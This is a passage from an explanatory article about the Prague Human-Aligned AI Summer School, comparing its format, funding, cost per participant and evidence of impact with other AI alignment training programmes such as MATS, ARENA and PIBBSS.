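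The organisers' own interests are easier to see in the work on many agents and complex systems, which appears in all three programmes from 2024 to 2026. The group that Kulveit coordinates describes its subject in the Center for Theoretical Study's *Natural and artificial intelligence* as systems that involve both people and AI. It draws on machine learning, information theory, network theory and ecology, a mix of fields much like the one the organisers invited to the 2022 school. The 2025 strategy area is even more closely linked to the organisers' interests, since Kulveit and Nora Ammann, another member of the group, co-wrote a paper that January setting out the argument about gradual disempowerment.

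Bounded rationality is less clearly a permanent subject, since the organisers named it in 2025 but not among the main topics for 2024 or 2026. It does fit their interests. A staff page from ESPR, a summer programme for teenagers, lists value learning, game theory and bounded rationality as interests of the organiser Tomáš Gavenčiak, and PAIR lists active inference among Kulveit's. Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive and act by reducing the mismatch between their predictions and their senses, and its mathematics is closely related to Braun's.

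The organisers' research has also moved in the same direction as the curriculum. Gavenčiak has a background in theoretical computer science, but has since published a toolkit for experiments with several interacting AIs, measurements of how a language model's beliefs change as it reasons, and several posts on AI evaluations. So it is hard to tell how much the organisers shaped the programme around their own work and how much both followed the field. But they shared the teaching with others. Of the ten speakers in 2025, only Kulveit and Kovarik were among the four people who announced the next school.

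## How does the school compare with other alignment training, and does it work?

In 2018, one of the organisers contrasted the school, which offered talks, with AI Safety Camp, which gave participants time for research. Most alignment training still offers one or the other. The Prague school is one of the shortest programmes and doesn't require participants to produce anything, so outsiders have little to judge it by. There is no known participant survey, retrospective, or record of what participants did afterwards.

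The organiser thought they might one day try mixing the two formats, but nobody can get far with a research project in four days.

### Length, entry and output

| Programme | Length | Intended participants | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prague school | 4 days | Technically strong people, including newcomers to alignment | Lectures, workshops and discussion |
| Cooperative AI Summer School | 5 days | Early-career people already in or near the field | Talks and group projects |
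| ML4Good | A bootcamp | Early-career professionals | Machine learning and alignment skills |
| ARENA | 5 weeks in 2026 | Future alignment researchers and engineers | Hands-on work with language models |
| MATS | 8 weeks in 2022 | Promising alignment researchers | Research with a mentor |
| ERA | A summer | Research fellows | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| PIBBSS | 3 months in 2024 | Mostly researchers with a PhD or close to one, from other fields | Research with a mentor |

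The Cooperative AI Summer School is the closest in form to the Prague school. It teaches how AI systems and people with different interests can work together, which overlaps with the Prague sessions on many agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2026*, the organisers planned five days in Canada that August, with more project work than in earlier years. Applicants had to submit something they had written on the subject in the past two years, and a good blog post was as acceptable as a published paper. The foundation advised people with nothing to submit to start with its online course. A mathematician who had never written about alignment could apply to the Prague school without this preparation.

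ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, in London) and ML4Good teach practical skills. ARENA's five weeks of exercises also show how good each participant is, whereas a lecturer in Prague could hardly rank the audience after four days. When Joseph Bloom applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for money to study the inner workings of a small AI system, a referee told the fund that he had been among the top three participants at ARENA. The fund gave him $50,000.

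Research fellowships produce even more that can be assessed. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs participants with established researchers, and many participants continue their projects afterwards. In the period covered by EA Funds' April 2023 report, the Long-Term Future Fund made at least seven grants, worth about $461,000, for people to continue or follow up their MATS work. That is more than the fund's total known grants to the Prague school. The school may also have started some people on research, but grant applicants are much less likely to mention a lecture they heard than a fellowship project they worked on.

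### Open Philanthropy's grants to the other programmes

Open Philanthropy supported most of these programmes directly, usually with far more money than the school has received from anyone.

| Programme | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $3,382,029 | June 2024 | Two rounds of the programme |
| MATS | $660,000 | December 2024 | Research projects, winter 2024–25 |
| ARENA | £845,790 (about $1,037,000) | January 2025 | The training programme |
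| PIBBSS | $1,686,290 | May 2025 | Summer fellowship |
| ERA | £809,000 | Unknown, after January 2023 | Summer fellowship in Cambridge |
| ML4Good | £114,504 (about $140,000) | Unknown, probably early 2025 | In-person bootcamps |

The first MATS figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* and the second from Good Ventures' *MATS Research*. Open Philanthropy also listed two grants totalling $2,321,550 for the same winter's research projects. They may include the $660,000 or be additional to it, so the $660,000 is best read as a minimum.

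ARENA's grant grew slightly after Open Philanthropy announced it. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists £817,200, while Longterm Wiki's page of the same name lists the larger amount, from a May 2025 update. PIBBSS received its money in three grants, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS*.

The ERA entry contains a mistake. Open Philanthropy converted £809,000 to $832,814, or about $1.03 to the pound, but the pound has been worth well over that ever since the previous ERA grant in January 2023. One of the two figures is probably out of date. Open Philanthropy used almost exactly the same exchange rate for ML4Good as for ARENA, so those two grants may have been made around the same time.

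No 2026 grant to any of these programmes is known, although the funder was still active in the area. Asya Bergal, the former chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, now works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team. Bergal (2026) wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and that MATS was among its biggest grantees.

The school's subject and format wouldn't have disqualified it from Open Philanthropy funding. In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy asked for projects that bring in new people, including people from outside computer science, and for events that build professional networks. It also paid for ML4Good's bootcamps and the five-day ODYSSEY conference, so the school wasn't too short to qualify.

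### Cost per participant

Dividing the Long-Term Future Fund's grants by planned attendance gives a rough cost per place at the school. This leaves out the 2018 grant because there is no attendance figure for the second school.

| School | Grant | Planned participants | Per participant | Per participant per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $110,000 | 150 | $733 | $183 |
| 2024 | $160,000 | 130 | $1,231 | $308 |
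| 2025 | $115,000 | 120 | $958 | $240 |

These amounts are one funder's contribution and probably fall short of the full cost, because they leave out the volunteers' work, any fees or travel costs that participants paid, and any other funding in 2025. The amount per person also depends on how many people attended. If only 90 came in 2025, the fund paid $1,278 for each of them.

The fund paid considerably more per person for another short event. In February 2023 it approved $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan with about 40 people, or about $1,800 each. Half of the planned guests were alignment researchers from Britain and the United States, so flights may account for much of the difference.

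A research fellowship costs far more per person than the school, but not necessarily more per day. In March 2023 the fund gave PIBBSS $100,000 to host six more fellows, or about $16,700 each. If they stayed for 10 to 12 weeks, the length given in an earlier PIBBSS grant description, the grant came to $200 to $240 a day for each fellow, well within the school's range.

None of this shows which programme is the better use of money, because they have different aims. The school introduces many people to a field, and PIBBSS helps a few to do research in it. If one in 50 participants at the 2025 school took up alignment work because of it, the fund would have spent about $48,000 per new researcher. The figure for PIBBSS would be about the same if one in three of its extra fellows took up alignment work because of the programme. If the school's rate were one in 500, its figure would be $479,000.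 Nobody has published the rate for either programme, and a comparison would also have to consider how good the new researchers were and how much sooner they started.

### What is known about results

The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) gives the only reasons on record from a funder for supporting the school. The fund's managers stated that their $21,000 grant was for the school's second year. They thought the first school appeared to have gone well, based on public materials and on what some of them knew privately about participants and their experiences. They believed that such courses are valuable if the content, participants and logistics are good, and they were confident that these would be.

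So they judged the quality of the event rather than its results, which is reasonable, since the first school had ended less than four months earlier. They also ran a very short application process to finish before the end-of-year giving season, and left some promising applications undecided for lack of time.

The fund approved its 2022 grant in March, well before the July date in its database, but published only a one-line description of it. Its later decisions are still some evidence in the school's favour. The managers raised their standards at the end of 2022 and then made their largest grant to the school in January 2024. By then they could have seen reports from the organisers or heard from attendees, though outsiders can't tell whether they did.

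Any such private knowledge will matter less now that the managers have decided to close the fund. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) explains that its successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new name so that the new team can earn its own reputation. Some of the old managers will help distribute most of the remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a joint funding round, so the organisers may still meet people who know the school. But a new grantmaker would have good reason to ask what became of the 2018 students.

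*Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, an attendee's summary of the first school, expresses doubt about how much would be remembered. Three days after the school, the attendee's memories were already fading, and writing the summary was partly a way to keep them. It would be unfair to make much of this, since people forget most lectures and the organisers also wanted participants to meet each other and find problems to work on.

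Other programmes have published more. The Cooperative AI Foundation surveyed attendees of its 2024 summer school, and 74% said it had increased their motivation to pursue careers in cooperative AI, according to Tilli (2025) in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*. This is encouraging, but the survey measured self-reported motivation among people who had already chosen to attend. Some of those who reported an increase may not have acted on it, and others may have reported none because they were already fully motivated. Tilli acknowledged that the foundation was young and that most of its work would take years to pay off. That caveat doesn't apply to the Prague school's first students, who have had eight years to start a career.

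PIBBSS gave more detail in its retrospective on the 2024 fellowship, which named twelve fellows and described their work. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied the features that researchers extract from a language model's internal activity and found that they occur together in patterns, not independently. Agustín Martínez Suñé worked on safety guarantees for AI agents and received a postdoctoral offer as a direct result of the fellowship. Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcomes gave them at least 7 out of 10.

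The organisers wrote this account themselves while looking for funding, and the mentors rated work they had supervised. A sceptic can still read Clarke's results and judge them. PIBBSS also kept a fuller version for funders, and the Prague organisers may well have done something similar, in which case they have collected more evidence than they have published.

#### The 2023 career survey

The largest relevant survey is one that Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team ran in 2023. The team asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Each person could name four influences and had no list to choose from. The answers included partners and "inherent curiosity", but 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were the most common, at 25%.

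The Prague school isn't in the published table, whose smallest entries have five mentions from 329 people. Its absence is weak evidence against the school, since MATS, which now has one of the best reputations in the field, got only six mentions. The Prague school had also run only three times by then, most recently the summer before, and a student from that year might still have been finishing a degree.

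The survey can't establish that short events work in general either, because the team questioned people who had entered the field or were on their way into it. Someone who attended a few workshops and then chose a different career would probably not have been in the sample.

### The case for a short school, and the objections

A short school can reach people who would never apply for a fellowship. A PhD student can spare four days in July without asking a supervisor for a term off, and can find out whether the subject appeals. This helps only if the student follows it up, so the school's value depends partly on MATS, ARENA and the fellowships. A student who would have applied to those programs anyway gains less from the school.

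Meeting people may matter more than the lectures. Bergal speculates, from anecdotes, that in-person events lead people who have followed the subject online in a detached way to take a change of career seriously. In one of Bergal's examples, a researcher called Max talked to someone at a small retreat in California who offered him a teaching job at a machine learning bootcamp. He stayed in the area for six weeks instead of the three days he had expected, and the job led to an internship and later a permanent post. In *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, mavivi95 remembered the community more than the technical content.

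Max's story also illustrates the problem of self-selection. He had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well. People like him may find their way into the field whatever the organisers do. But Max hadn't known that anyone was working on the problem, and other people introduced him to the work. A school can provide that introduction even if it never changes anyone's mind.

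It is hard to know what participants would have done without the school, but the organisers could find out more than they have. In a year with more good applicants than places, they could compare the later careers of the people they only just accepted and those they only just turned down. The two groups should be similar, so a large difference would probably be due to the school. This wouldn't have worked well in 2025, because the school was slow to fill. The organisers could still have asked participants two years later what they were doing and whether the school had influenced it.

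Prague's location is a smaller advantage. MATS began in Berkeley, and ARENA, ERA and the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship were all in England, so a student in Warsaw or Vienna has a much shorter journey to the school than to any of them. The journey is a small part of a three-month fellowship, but it could easily decide whether someone comes for four days. The fund made a similar argument for the workshop in Japan, where one of its managers knew of very little earlier outreach to strong academic groups.

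A newer objection applies to all training for beginners. In a discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter guessed that about half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research, and said they would already put less effort into recruiting beginners. Another replied that little of what people in the field achieve comes from their own research, and that the most capable newcomers will use AI to improve their work.

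If the first commenter is right, courses in engineering skills will probably suffer sooner than a school that teaches people how to think about alignment. But the Prague organisers also want to produce researchers, and a student who attended in 2026 may need several years to become one.
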